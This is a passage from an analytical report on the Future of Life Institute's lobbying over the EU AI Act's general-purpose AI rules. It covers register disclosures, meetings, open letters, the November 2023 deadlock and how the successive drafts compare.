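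The financial information a registrant must disclose depends on whose interests it represents. Companies and trade associations estimate their yearly lobbying costs in brackets, from under €10,000 to €10 million or more. Consultancies name their clients and the revenue from each. Organisations that do not represent commercial interests, which normally include charities like FLI, give their total budget and main types of funding. They also name any donor who gave both more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the budget. They don't have to disclose how much of their budget they spent on lobbying.

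Charities used to have to report their lobbying spending in the register. That duty ended on 20 September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a profile on a website that republishes register data. The agreement behind the change gives no reason for it. Presumably the drafters thought that a company's interests are obvious, while the public learns more about a charity from its funders than from its lobbying spending.

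ALTER-EU, a network of groups that campaign for lobbying transparency, disliked the result. It warned that people would mistake a charity's whole budget for its lobbying budget, making large charities look as powerful in Brussels as large companies. It also thought it unfair that trade associations did not have to name their biggest funders. With a coalition of other non-profits, it asked for every organisation to declare both its lobbying budget and its main sources of money. The Commission was sympathetic but said any change would have to wait for a review due by July 2025.

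FLI's overall finances are a poor guide to what it spent in Brussels. InfluenceWatch, a website about American advocacy groups, reports in its profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* that FLI received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665.8 million in 2021 but had an income of only $624,714 in 2023.

### FLI's declared costs and staff

FLI joined the register one week before the new agreement took effect on 1 July 2021, so it registered under the old rules, which required it to estimate its lobbying costs. An unofficial copy of its entry lists €17,500 for 2020. This is the midpoint of the €10,000 to €24,999 bracket, so FLI probably declared the bracket and whoever copied the data used the midpoint. The amount is plausible because FLI had no Brussels office that year.

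FLI had no duty to publish a lobbying budget from late 2021 until the deal of December 2023, while governments and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were writing rules for general-purpose AI.

FLI's EU team consisted of Brakel and Uuk when their public question-and-answer thread, *AMA*, opened on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 January 2022. They were advertising for a policy analyst to join them. Brakel was also working on a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the team had fewer than two full-time people for the Act just before FLI published its draft articles that March.

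FLI later volunteered a figure for its costs. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), a page on which an AI model checked a claim against FLI's register entry, quotes FLI as putting its 2024 spending on EU advocacy at €446,619. The figure covers staff salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. A company spending that much would have declared the €400,000 to €499,999 bracket, far below the top one.

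The €446,619 is still between 18 and 45 times what FLI spent in 2020, depending on where in the bracket the earlier sum fell. Negotiators had reached a deal on the law by December 2023, and the Council gave final approval in May 2024. Unless FLI's spending was very uneven over the year, most of the money went on work done after the law was adopted, not on getting general-purpose AI into it.

The staff figures in the same entry have a similar problem. According to Longterm Wiki, the entry listed six people whose combined time equalled 3.25 full-time jobs. Organisations report their staff numbers as of the date they update their entry, but their costs for the last complete financial year. The entry gives costs for the whole of 2024, so it must date from 2025 or later, and the six people were FLI's team after the Act had entered into force.

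FLI's six lobbyists were not necessarily all employees, because registrants are supposed to include any interns, volunteers and outside consultants who lobby for them. Registrants record each person's lobbying time as 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a full-time job, and FLI's six spent just over half their time on lobbying, on average. The claim under review listed five people, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time jobs, and three passes to Parliament, whereas the AI model found no current passes. The two sets of numbers probably come from different versions of the entry.

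Dentons' past declarations, which the EU keeps on its open data portal, could help fill the gap. A consultancy must declare each client, a bracket for the revenue and the EU laws the work concerned, so a run of declarations would show which years Dentons worked for FLI and whether that work covered the AI Act. If Dentons was already working for FLI in 2022 or 2023, FLI had more capacity in the years that mattered most than its two-person team of early 2022 suggests.

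### FLI's entries in the German register

Germany has its own register for organisations that lobby the federal parliament (the Bundestag) or the federal government. According to Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), FLI first registered there on 31 January 2022, the same day Brakel and Uuk opened their thread.

The German form has a section for the specific laws an organisation is trying to influence. Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) gives FLI's aim for the AI Act in one sentence, as the regulation of general-purpose AI models. The declaration confirms that FLI itself regarded this as its goal in the Act, although it had also asked for whistleblower protection, complaint rights and many other measures in its position papers.

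The declaration does not show that FLI had this aim before the drafters took it up, because it dates from 26 June 2024, five weeks after the Council approved the law. It also uses the final law's word, "models", whereas FLI's papers of 2022 and 2023 mostly used "systems". Evidence that FLI had the aim earlier has to come from the papers.

That version of the entry lasted eight days. A year later, the same record had a new title, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), and a new request. FLI now asked for the code of practice to require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The code sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. FLI had already sought outside assessment in its draft Article 4b of March 2022 and again in July 2023. The third request, made weeks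 before the rules began to apply, suggests that the Act had not given FLI what it wanted.

FLI's German figures deserve little weight. For 2025 it declared lobbying costs of €0 and 0.00 full-time staff, but in the same entry it named Brakel, Tegmark and a colleague, Anna Hehir, as people who lobby directly. It also reported occasional events and meetings with politicians, and said it lobbies partly through third parties. The likeliest explanation is that FLI did so little in Germany that it rounded the figures down to zero. By June 2026 FLI's list of projects no longer included the Act and contained only a treaty on autonomous weapons.

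### Meetings with the Commission

An organisation's entry in the EU register also shows its meetings with commissioners, members of their cabinets and the directors-general who run the Commission's departments. These officials have two weeks to publish a record of each meeting. The unofficial copy of FLI's entry lists seven such meetings.

FLI's count of seven meetings is only rough. LobbyFacts warns that some meetings appear twice, apparently because the Commission edits a listing after publishing it. The Future Society, another American non-profit that works on AI policy, also has seven meetings on its profile, but two of them look like the same video call of 24 August 2022 with a member of Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič's cabinet. FLI's total also covers meetings on any subject, including those held after the Act was finished, so it isn't enough to establish that FLI argued for rules on general-purpose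 AI to a commissioner's office while the text could still be changed.

The Future Society's list is a better guide to what such records can reveal, because it has dates, names and subjects. In the nine weeks before the deal of 8 December 2023, the organisation had three video calls about the Act at cabinet level:

- 6 October: Werner Stengg, listed under Vice-President Věra Jourová
- 23 November: Maurits-Jan Prinz, from the cabinet of Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market
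- 30 November: Stengg again.

These calls have some bearing on FLI because it gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, about 18% of that organisation's budget. The grant doesn't make the calls FLI's own. The Future Society declared that it represented only its own interests, and it had bigger donors than FLI. But a count of only FLI's own meetings and staff would leave out its funding of another organisation that lobbied on the same law. The EU Transparency Register asks organisations to list bodies they sponsor or contribute to in the course of their lobbying, though a general grant might not qualify.

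Even a complete list of meetings would give only the subject of each, which for the call on 23 November was "AI Act". The Future Society had published recommendations on general-purpose AI, regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing new products under supervision) and European benchmarks, and the entry does not show which of these, if any, it raised with Prinz.

The lists also leave out meetings with most Commission officials. Until December 2024, only commissioners, cabinet members and directors-general had to publish their meetings, according to Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group. The Commission then extended the duty to all its managers, about 1,100 more people. During the AI Act negotiations, neither FLI nor the head of the unit responsible for the text had to publish any meetings between them.

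### Parliament's negotiators

Parliament's rules were stricter for the MEPs with the most influence over the Act. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament approves new rules for a common mandatory Transparency Register*, rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs already had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Benifei, Tudorache and the shadow rapporteurs should therefore have listed any appointment with FLI, and a claim that FLI met one of them privately ought to cite a listing. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, used these lists to calculate that 66% of MEPs' meetings on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests.

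It is harder to tell whether FLI influenced Axel Voss, whose draft opinion it credited with an earlier version of its approach. If FLI had suggested the idea to him first, that would be strong evidence of influence, but its remark is equally consistent with Voss having thought of the idea himself or heard it from someone else. Only a meeting or an email from before the draft opinion could show where he got it.

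FLI put its case to both rapporteurs in public. On 21 March 2022, Tegmark spoke by video link at Parliament's hearing on the AI Act. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, called this FLI's debut there. Tegmark told MEPs that the Act was not future-proof, and that the main remedy was to make general-purpose systems comply with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He also made FLI's usual argument that the exemption then in the draft would shift liability onto European companies.

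FLI was asking for much more than this on paper. Its draft articles of that month contained five other duties and an inspection by an outside body. Tegmark may also have mentioned those, but Article 15 is the only specific requirement in FLI's own account of the hearing. That requirement was probably the easiest of FLI's requests to defend, since few MEPs would want to argue that a widely used system need not be accurate or secure.

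Most of the other speakers in Jones's account took a similar position on general-purpose AI. Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, compared it to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when they don't know how customers will use them. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, said the Act assumed one system with one type of risk and one user, which was not how AI worked in practice. Stuart Russell, like FLI, wanted the large vendor's system assessed at the source. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, instead called for whoever deploys a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

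Tudorache then said that the Act should be "truly horizontal", meaning it should apply across all sectors, with "as few exclusions as possible". Jones took this as apparent support for the speakers' points, but FLI had an interest in reading it that way, and a politician can favour few exclusions without having decided how to treat language models. Still, Parliament's lead negotiators had heard the case against the exemption eight months before ChatGPT's release and fifteen months before Parliament adopted its position.

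The hearing is weaker evidence for FLI's own influence, because Tudorache heard much the same argument from at least four people. They were not entirely independent of one another, though. Russell had signed FLI's open letter in 2020, FLI credited ALLAI with its argument about small firms, and Brakel and Uuk mentioned in January 2022 that FLI had backed a statement on the Act by EDRi. FLI was part of a loose alliance, and it is difficult to say how much influence any one member had.

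### National governments

The Council produced the first official text on general-purpose AI, but the register contains very little about lobbying there because the EU's rules barely apply to national officials. Under the European Union agreement, a government can choose to require lobbyists to register before they approach its permanent representation, its negotiating office in Brussels. Lobbyists can also approach a ministry in Paris or Prague directly, where only national rules apply.

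When asked on the forum whether FLI worked directly with member states, FLI staff said the organisation had "engaged with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, Netherlands, France, and a few other countries". They added that France held the Council presidency at the time, with Czechia and Sweden to follow, and that work in those countries was "definitely important".

But the answer leaves out what the contacts were about. The question came in a list that was mostly about the AI Act, which suggests that the contacts were at least partly about it. But elsewhere in the thread, Brakel and Uuk explained that FLI worked on the Act mainly with the EU institutions and went to national capitals mainly about autonomous weapons. Since the Council is an EU institution, FLI could still have talked with its members about the Act. It is equally unclear whether FLI's registration in Germany concerned the Act, since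 the one German effort Brakel and Uuk described was an open letter from AI researchers about autonomous weapons.

Slovenia, whose presidency wrote the exemption of November 2021, is not among the countries FLI named. France is the most interesting of those it did name, because FLI reported contact with France one month into the French presidency, when France had just taken over the Slovenian draft. If French officials discussed general-purpose AI with FLI that winter, FLI had direct access to the people drafting the text. Emails or meeting notes from the French government or the Council could show whether they did, and people can request them under freedom of information rules.

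The same questioner had asked FLI how it chose its channels of influence, how many countries supported its amendments and which of the three institutions had been most receptive. In the thread, FLI's staff answered only the question about countries, and they sent "some additional answers" by private message.

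## FLI's public campaign: open letters, articles, a website and a newsletter

Few records exist of FLI's private contacts, but FLI also argued its case publicly in articles and open letters whose dates, signatures and wording anyone can check. It ran a website about the Act from 2021 and a newsletter from 2022.

### An article and a joint letter in 2022

In late May 2022 the Brussels news site Euractiv published *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, by Kris Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and FLI's Risto Uuk. The article began with a language model that Meta had just released to researchers, and which Meta admitted was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes. Shrishak and Uuk objected that the Act as it then stood would make users solely responsible for the safety of such a system. They wanted the law to treat developers as providers, and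 companies that apply the systems as "exactly that: users" (quoted by the think tank Open Future in *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI*, 2022). They added that a recent report by Parliament's two lead committees had failed to clarify the point.

The article was blunter than the position paper FLI published the same month. Under FLI's draft Article 4c, the firm selling a recruitment tool and the developer of the underlying model could both be providers. If the firm were only a user, the developer would be the only provider of a hiring tool it might never have seen, and it is unclear who would check that the tool was fit for hiring. Newspaper articles have to simplify, but an official who read only this one would have seen a proposal that was easier to attack.

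In September ten European software associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, in a letter that Open Future summarised in *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). Four weeks later, on 25 October, ten non-profits sent members of the European Parliament the opposite request, under the heading *Call for better protections of people affected at the source of the AI value chain* (2022). FLI and The Future Society signed it with eight groups that work on digital rights or civil liberties:

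- Access Now
- Bits of Freedom
- Electronic Frontier Norway
- the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law
- EDRi
- Homo Digitalis
- ICCL
- Panoptykon.

Several of the eight belong to EDRi's network, so the letter had fewer than ten independent voices behind it.

The signatories wanted providers of general-purpose systems to meet all the requirements in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, regardless of how they later made the systems available. That was stricter than FLI's own Article 4a, under which providers would have to meet most of those requirements only as far as possible. But the letter left out FLI's most demanding request, assessment by an outside body.

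The signatories' argument was mostly about which companies could fix problems in these systems. A single system, they wrote, can be the foundation for several hundred applications, and any failure in it will carry over to all of them. They said companies further down the chain usually can't change the model, don't know why its developers designed it as they did, and couldn't make sense of the data even if they had access. They described the developers as "only a handful" of very well-resourced companies. The language model BLOOM, one of the letter's own examples, doesn't fit that description because volunteer researchers built it using a French public supercomputer.

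The signatories did not want to let users "off the hook". Users would be responsible for human oversight, and for any documentation, logging and extra testing that a particular high-risk use required, especially if the provider could not have foreseen that use. This division was more sensible than the one in the Euractiv article, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that providers meet *all* the high-risk requirements, since human oversight is one of them.

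### Why digital rights groups signed

Open Future credited the letter to FLI in *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI in the scope* (2022). The letter lists the ten groups alphabetically and names no lead author, but its text suggests that FLI at least supplied material. Its definition of general-purpose AI is almost word for word the one Gutierrez and colleagues had proposed twenty days earlier, and a footnote cites their paper. The four harms it lists (extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data) are the ones in FLI's papers from that spring.

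These are also harms that digital rights groups already worked on, which largely explains why those groups signed. A reader could agree with the letter without believing that AI could wipe out humanity. The signatories mentioned a trend towards "more general and capable systems", but they ended with people's need for protection from manipulation, bias and discrimination.

The groups had also been using similar language for a year. On 30 November 2021, 114 organisations published a statement coordinated by EDRi. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, they asked for a "future-proof" law that dealt with the structural and societal effects of AI. According to JURIST's *Civil groups urge EU to amend AI law for fundamental rights protection* (2021), the first of their nine goals was a more flexible approach to deciding which systems count as risky. FLI had made similar complaints that August.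 FLI said it had backed an EDRi statement, quite possibly this one, in which case the support went both ways.

Later events suggest that the rights groups had their own reasons for the demand. In April 2023 researchers led by the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and others published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI, and more than 50 people and institutions signed it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the attention given to extreme risks, was one of its leaders. People who disagreed with FLI about the future of AI could still agree with it about who should be responsible for a language model. The alliance helped FLI because MEPs who might have ignored a little-known American institute knew EDRi and Access Now well. But because the rights groups had their own reasons to make the same demand, it is harder to credit FLI with whatever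 the letter achieved.

### A website and a newsletter about the law

FLI's website on the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu, has an official-looking address, although any EU resident can register a .eu address. The earliest dated post found on it is Uuk (2021), *The AI Act*, from 27 August, about three weeks after FLI sent the Commission its feedback on the proposal. During the negotiations, the site offered news, documents and analyses of the draft law. It has since added a searchable text of the Act, a compliance checker, a guide for small businesses, and French, German and Spanish versions.

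The newsletter probably began in the spring of 2022. FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) covers the two weeks to 12 December 2022, and counting back at one issue a fortnight gives a start in late March. FLI has skipped some fortnights since then, so it could have started somewhat earlier. Uuk writes the newsletter, and issue 103 came out in June 2026.

By 2026 FLI was advertising more than 40,000 subscribers and calling the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers". Risto Uuk's contributor page on the news site Tech Policy Press puts the number above 45,000 and describes the website as one of the top results in searches for the AI Act. These figures date from after the law's adoption, so they don't show how many people read the newsletter in 2022 or 2023. They also don't show how many readers make policy. Far fewer than 40,000 people work on AI law in the EU's institutions,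 and many subscribers are presumably lawyers, consultants and company staff who need to comply with the Act.

FLI discloses its role more prominently in some places than in others. The first sentence of issue 19 describes the newsletter as "by the Future of Life Institute". The website's footer names FLI as the site's operator and gives its Transparency Register number, which suggests that FLI regards the site as part of its policy work. On the "About us" page, FLI invites questions about its recommendations on the Act and lists Brakel and Uuk as contacts. But the newsletter's archive page has only Uuk's name, and someone who arrives at the site from a search engine has to scroll to the bottom of the page to learn who runs it. Issue 19 also does not mention that FLI was lobbying on the law the newsletter covered.

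The reporting in that issue is fairly even-handed. Besides legislative news, it has six summaries of other people's work. One covers Access Now's statement on migration, and another covers the Center for Data Innovation's argument that the draft would wrongly class ordinary smartphones as high-risk. FLI added no rebuttal, although the center is affiliated with ITIF, the think tank that had told policymakers to ignore FLI's open letter in 2020. Two other summaries happened to support FLI's aims. Speakers at a Mozilla event on general-purpose AI had wanted duties to fall on whoever could best meet them, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had called for a strong EU AI Office, which FLI itself requested the following July. A single issue is too little to establish a bias, and any newsletter on the Act might have chosen the same items that fortnight.

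FLI could benefit from the newsletter without slanting its coverage. To produce it, a very small team had to follow every draft and every other group's position, which is useful to a lobbyist. It gave Uuk a reason to contact officials and gave them a reason to open his emails. A steady supply of items on general-purpose AI would also have kept the subject in front of readers who might otherwise have thought about face recognition or credit scoring. And since FLI hosted its May 2022 position paper on the same site, anyone who came to look up the law could find FLI's proposed amendments to it. These benefits are plausible but can't be measured, and no document shows an official changing a draft because of something in the newsletter.

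### How Brussels received the pause letter

FLI's best-known open letter, published in March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*). FLI later counted over 30,000 signatories. The laboratories did not pause, and many researchers criticised the letter. Although it was not about the AI Act, the people writing the law in Brussels replied to it.

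Twelve MEPs published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) on 17 April. The signatories were both rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, eight shadow rapporteurs, including Axel Voss, and two members who had drafted opinions on the Act for other committees. The twelve came from five political groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

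The MEPs wrote that they shared some of the concerns in FLI's letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They did not support a pause. They agreed with what they called the letter's core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI, and urged companies to be more open with regulators.

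They also described the Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses and said that powerful general-purpose systems needed a complementary set of rules. They said they were "determined to provide" rules tailored to foundation models within the Act. Less than four weeks later, Parliament's lead committees voted for a text with such rules.

This is the clearest written evidence that anything FLI did in public reached the drafters, because they named FLI and responded to it. It is much weaker evidence that the letter caused the rules. The MEPs said that the recent arrival of powerful AI, and the public's wide access to it, had prompted them to "pause and reflect" on their work. Fox News reported that Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the issue needed serious attention. "Another" implies that there had been earlier signals, such as the case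 that Tegmark and others put to Tudorache at the March 2022 hearing. The text must also have been well advanced by April, because it was ready for a committee vote in May.

Uuk himself does not mention the pause letter when he recounts, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), how general-purpose AI got into the law. He writes that FLI and others had pointed out the gap in 2021, and that ChatGPT then made it "politically impossible to ignore". He has little reason to play down his employer's most famous campaign, so the omission is some evidence that the letter had little effect on the decision to include the rules. The letter's most likely effect was to give MEPs an occasion to commit publicly to rules they were already preparing. That could still have mattered later in the year, when three governments tried to remove those rules.

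### The deadlock of November 2023

The negotiations seemed close to a conclusion until October 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Digital Transformation Notes* (2023). Spain held the Council presidency and had proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Several member states, including France and Germany, then opposed it, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes a meeting with the Council in the second week of November that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early.

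On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint "non-paper" (an informal discussion document) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. It rests on the principle that the Act should regulate the application of AI, not the technology as such. The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI *systems* that people could put to specific uses. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for the underlying foundation models, and opposed a two-tier approach to those models.

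The mandatory part was the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and limits. The three governments suggested that a card might give the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check that developers applied the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

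Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, illustrated the result by noting that the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. The firm with the recruitment tool would have been roughly where the Commission's 2021 proposal had left it, except that it would have had a model card. Germany had a local developer to consider in Aleph Alpha, as France did in Mistral, and industry had lobbied hard against rules for foundation models.

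FLI responded within three days with a table titled *Miles Apart* (2023), published on 21 November, the day national officials were due to discuss foundation models in the Council. It compared the non-paper with the Spanish compromise, the adopted positions of Parliament and Council, and a recent White House executive order on AI. Digital Watch, a digital policy site that reprinted the table, listed its five headings as safety obligations, monitoring of computing power, oversight by a governance body, codes of conduct, and information sharing. FLI concluded that the non-paper had the fewest provisions on general-purpose AI and fell below even the American order.

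The comparison with the Council's own position was the most awkward for the three governments, because they belonged to the Council that had adopted it less than a year earlier. But counting provisions is a crude way to compare laws, and FLI chose the headings. FLI also called the proposed code "voluntary". The non-paper called it "mandatory", but with no penalties at the start, FLI's word was probably closer to how the code would have worked.

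The Future of Life Institute later gave a longer answer on a web page, *Protect the EU AI Act*, which addressed the claim that regulators deal only with finished products, never with the equivalent of a model. FLI replied that OpenAI charged for access to its models and so treated them as products. Some people had compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop anyone from hitting someone with it. FLI preferred a comparison with guns, where limits on design and distribution reduce deaths whoever ends up holding the weapon. Neither comparison is very good, because a language model has many more harmless uses than a gun and can do much more damage than a hammer. FLI made a stronger argument when it said that biased training data would lead to more discriminatory output no matter what the companies building on a model did, which is the recruitment firm's problem.

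On codes of conduct, FLI pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code of practice on disinformation and that the Commission could not stop it. On model cards, it noted that Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and that developers already used them widely, so requiring them would change little. The cards also relied on developers' own assessments of their work. FLI wanted compulsory testing, some of it external, and preferred the much longer list of documents in Parliament's text.

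These were good objections, but FLI exaggerated when it said the proposal exempted foundation models from regulation "entirely". The three governments had proposed a compulsory document, a body to check it and possible later sanctions. FLI also expressed worry about dangerous capabilities more openly on the page than in its 2022 papers. It mentioned instructions for making malware, building weapons and spreading pathogens, but not extinction.

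Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI and Skype, wrote an article with Uuk arguing that leaving foundation models out of the AI Act would hurt start-ups. FLI had made this argument about small firms before. Uuk also wrote a commentary for the American financial magazine *Barron's*. Tegmark argued on X with Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was leading Mistral's lobbying, and objected to former ministers lobbying on their old portfolios.

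FLI gathered the material in its monthly newsletter, which had more than 41,000 subscribers and is separate from its newsletter on the Act. FLI's *Save the EU AI Act* urged lawmakers to keep foundation models in the law and told readers to subscribe to the AI Act newsletter. It also claimed that over 80% of Europeans polled opposed the three governments' position. However, FLI described the poll, by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, as finding wide support for robust AI regulation, which people can want without having a view on whether it should apply to models or to systems.

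Others were making the same case. Bareis noted in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that German AI experts wrote to their government on 28 November. The same day, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid argued against the companies' demands in *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* (2023), a *TIME* article that FLI recommended to its readers. Amnesty International protested a day later, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). The experts wrote directly to one of the governments that needed persuading, whereas FLI's table, web page and newsletter were in English and addressed to a general audience.

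### The agreement in December

The Commission tried to break the deadlock with a compromise text that avoided the term "foundation models". It would have required makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring, with a code of conduct for models that posed a systemic risk. According to Digital Watch, Parliament would accept codes only in addition to binding transparency rules for all foundation models. A meeting on 27 November ended without progress. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center on foundation models, still described the Council as divided, with Spain favouring two tiers and France, Germany and Italy holding to self-regulation. Time was short because the European elections in June 2024 would be followed by a new Parliament and Commission.

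The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. By the time negotiators suspended it at 1 p.m. the next day, they had settled the rules on foundation models and general-purpose AI, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The full deal came on 8 December. *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (Fox, 2023) explained that all developers of such models would have binding transparency and documentation duties, and that those whose models posed systemic risks would also have to evaluate them and strengthen their cybersecurity. The three governments had lost on both of their main points, since the rules were binding and had two tiers.

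FLI's campaign seems unlikely to be the reason the three governments gave way. They did so in closed negotiations, and no public evidence connects their retreat to anything FLI wrote. Parliament did not need FLI to persuade it to hold its position. Benifei had already said on 15 November, before the non-paper and FLI's table, that leaving the rules to later acts was "not the desired scenario", as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Voss rejected the three governments' proposal within days. FLI may have helped slightly by supplying arguments to people who already agreed with it. Politico quoted its web page, for example.

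In its newsletter *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), FLI was fairly modest about its own role. It credited the deal to "pushback from AI experts, academics, civil society organizations, and many others" and then listed its articles, web page and table. The newsletter's list of the ten things FLI was proudest of that year begins with the pause letter and does not include the AI Act.

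## FLI's requests compared with the successive drafts and the final law

Between November 2021 and June 2024, the EU's drafters wrote five versions of the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Slovenia and France each wrote one while holding the Council presidency, the Council and Parliament each adopted one as a negotiating position, and the fifth became law. FLI published its own draft articles between the Slovenian and French versions.

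To compare them, suppose a developer with several hundred employees has trained a model about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and sells access to it for general use. One of its customers is the ten-person firm with the recruitment tool. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the firm would have had nearly all the duties and the developer almost none.

### The Slovenian definition and FLI's copy of it

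In the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), the Slovenian presidency changed the definition of "intended purpose" so that general-purpose systems did not have one. Under the new Article 52a, selling or using such a system did not by itself bring it under the law. Whoever put it to a high-risk use became the provider, even without modifying it. A developer of a GPT-4-class system would have had no new duties. A non-binding recital added that developers "should cooperate, as appropriate" with their customers.

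The presidency described general-purpose systems in the same recital, and FLI copied that description into its definition in 2022. Eighteen consecutive words are identical, from "able to perform generally applicable functions" through the list of examples to the closing "etc". The slashes in "image/speech recognition" and "audio/video generation" are also the same.

FLI's one addition to Slovenia's description of general-purpose systems reversed its legal effect. Slovenia had described the systems as having no intended purpose, so no rules applied, whereas FLI described them as having "multiple intended and unintended purposes", so the rules applied by default. The tactic was reasonable, since national officials had already seen the description and FLI only had to argue about its legal consequences. But FLI also kept the description's faults, which its own staff criticised that October.

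### The French articles of May 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and dropped the Slovenian approach. Its *Text de compromis de la présidence* (Council of the EU, 2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. These covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one, a description that fits nearly all capable language models.

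The French drafters also got around the problem of intended purpose by requiring developers of general-purpose systems to read that phrase in the high-risk rules as meaning the system's possible high-risk uses. In August 2021, FLI had similarly asked that providers assess all of a system's uses and foreseeable misuses.

The GPT-4-class developer would have had to:

- manage risks, control the quality of its training data and write technical documentation
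- meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- give customers instructions that explained the system's abilities and limits
- register the system, attach the CE mark and monitor the system after release
- give companies that built high-risk products on it the information they needed to comply.

France left out the requirements for automatic logs, human oversight and a quality management system. FLI's Article 4a had required developers to meet most of the high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". The French version would have been easier to enforce because regulators would not have had to argue with developers about what was possible.

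In other respects it was much weaker than FLI's. The developer checked its own compliance, without a notified body. Under Article 4c, the developer could escape all these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse", it had to act to prevent further misuse.

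Small and medium-sized companies were fully exempt. The EU defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A laboratory with 200 staff, a billion euros from investors and little revenue could therefore have qualified. FLI justified its articles largely by the needs of small firms, but the articles had no exemption for small developers.

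FLI had proposed articles numbered 4a to 4c, the same numbers as in the French text, but this does not establish that FLI prompted the French change of direction. The March paper on FLI's website is a second version, filed in August 2022, so its numbering could have come later. However, the May paper has the same articles and describes the French presidency as still "considering moving the article to 4a". FLI evidently wrote this before it saw the French text, but it already knew something of the presidency's plans, whether from an official, a leak or the press.

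The contents match less well than the numbers. France based its definition on Slovenia's and ignored FLI's addition about unintended purposes. It also left out the most distinctive parts of FLI's draft, the notified body and the rule that several companies could be providers at once. Most of what the two drafts share, such as the accuracy and registration requirements, was already in the Commission's rules for high-risk systems. FLI reported in May that several member states had commented on the Slovenian article and that France was reviewing their suggestions, so France had other reasons to change course.

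### The Council's general approach

Czechia held the presidency from July 2022 and revised the French articles further. Agence Europe reported in *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission’s means of action* that by late September the Czech proposals gave the Commission a role in setting the requirements for general-purpose AI. The general approach that ministers adopted on 6 December kept this idea.

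On paper, the Council's text was stricter than the French one because it applied all the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, including those on logs and human oversight. But none would have taken effect until the Commission adopted detailed rules called implementing acts. The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to write them, and could have adapted each requirement to what was technically feasible, so a developer of a GPT-4-class model reading the text in 2022 could not have known what its duties would be.

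The Council kept self-assessment and the exemption for developers that excluded high-risk uses. It narrowed the exemption for small companies to those without larger partner or linked companies. A leading developer could easily have used the exemption for excluding high-risk uses. OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023 already banned automated decisions about eligibility for jobs, credit or public assistance, so it would have needed to add only the remaining high-risk uses. A regulator could then have challenged the exclusion only by showing that OpenAI had good reason to expect misuse.

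The French presidency had drafted duties for developers six months before ChatGPT came out. After its release, lawmakers still changed which developers had duties and how heavy those duties were.

### Voss and the other MEPs

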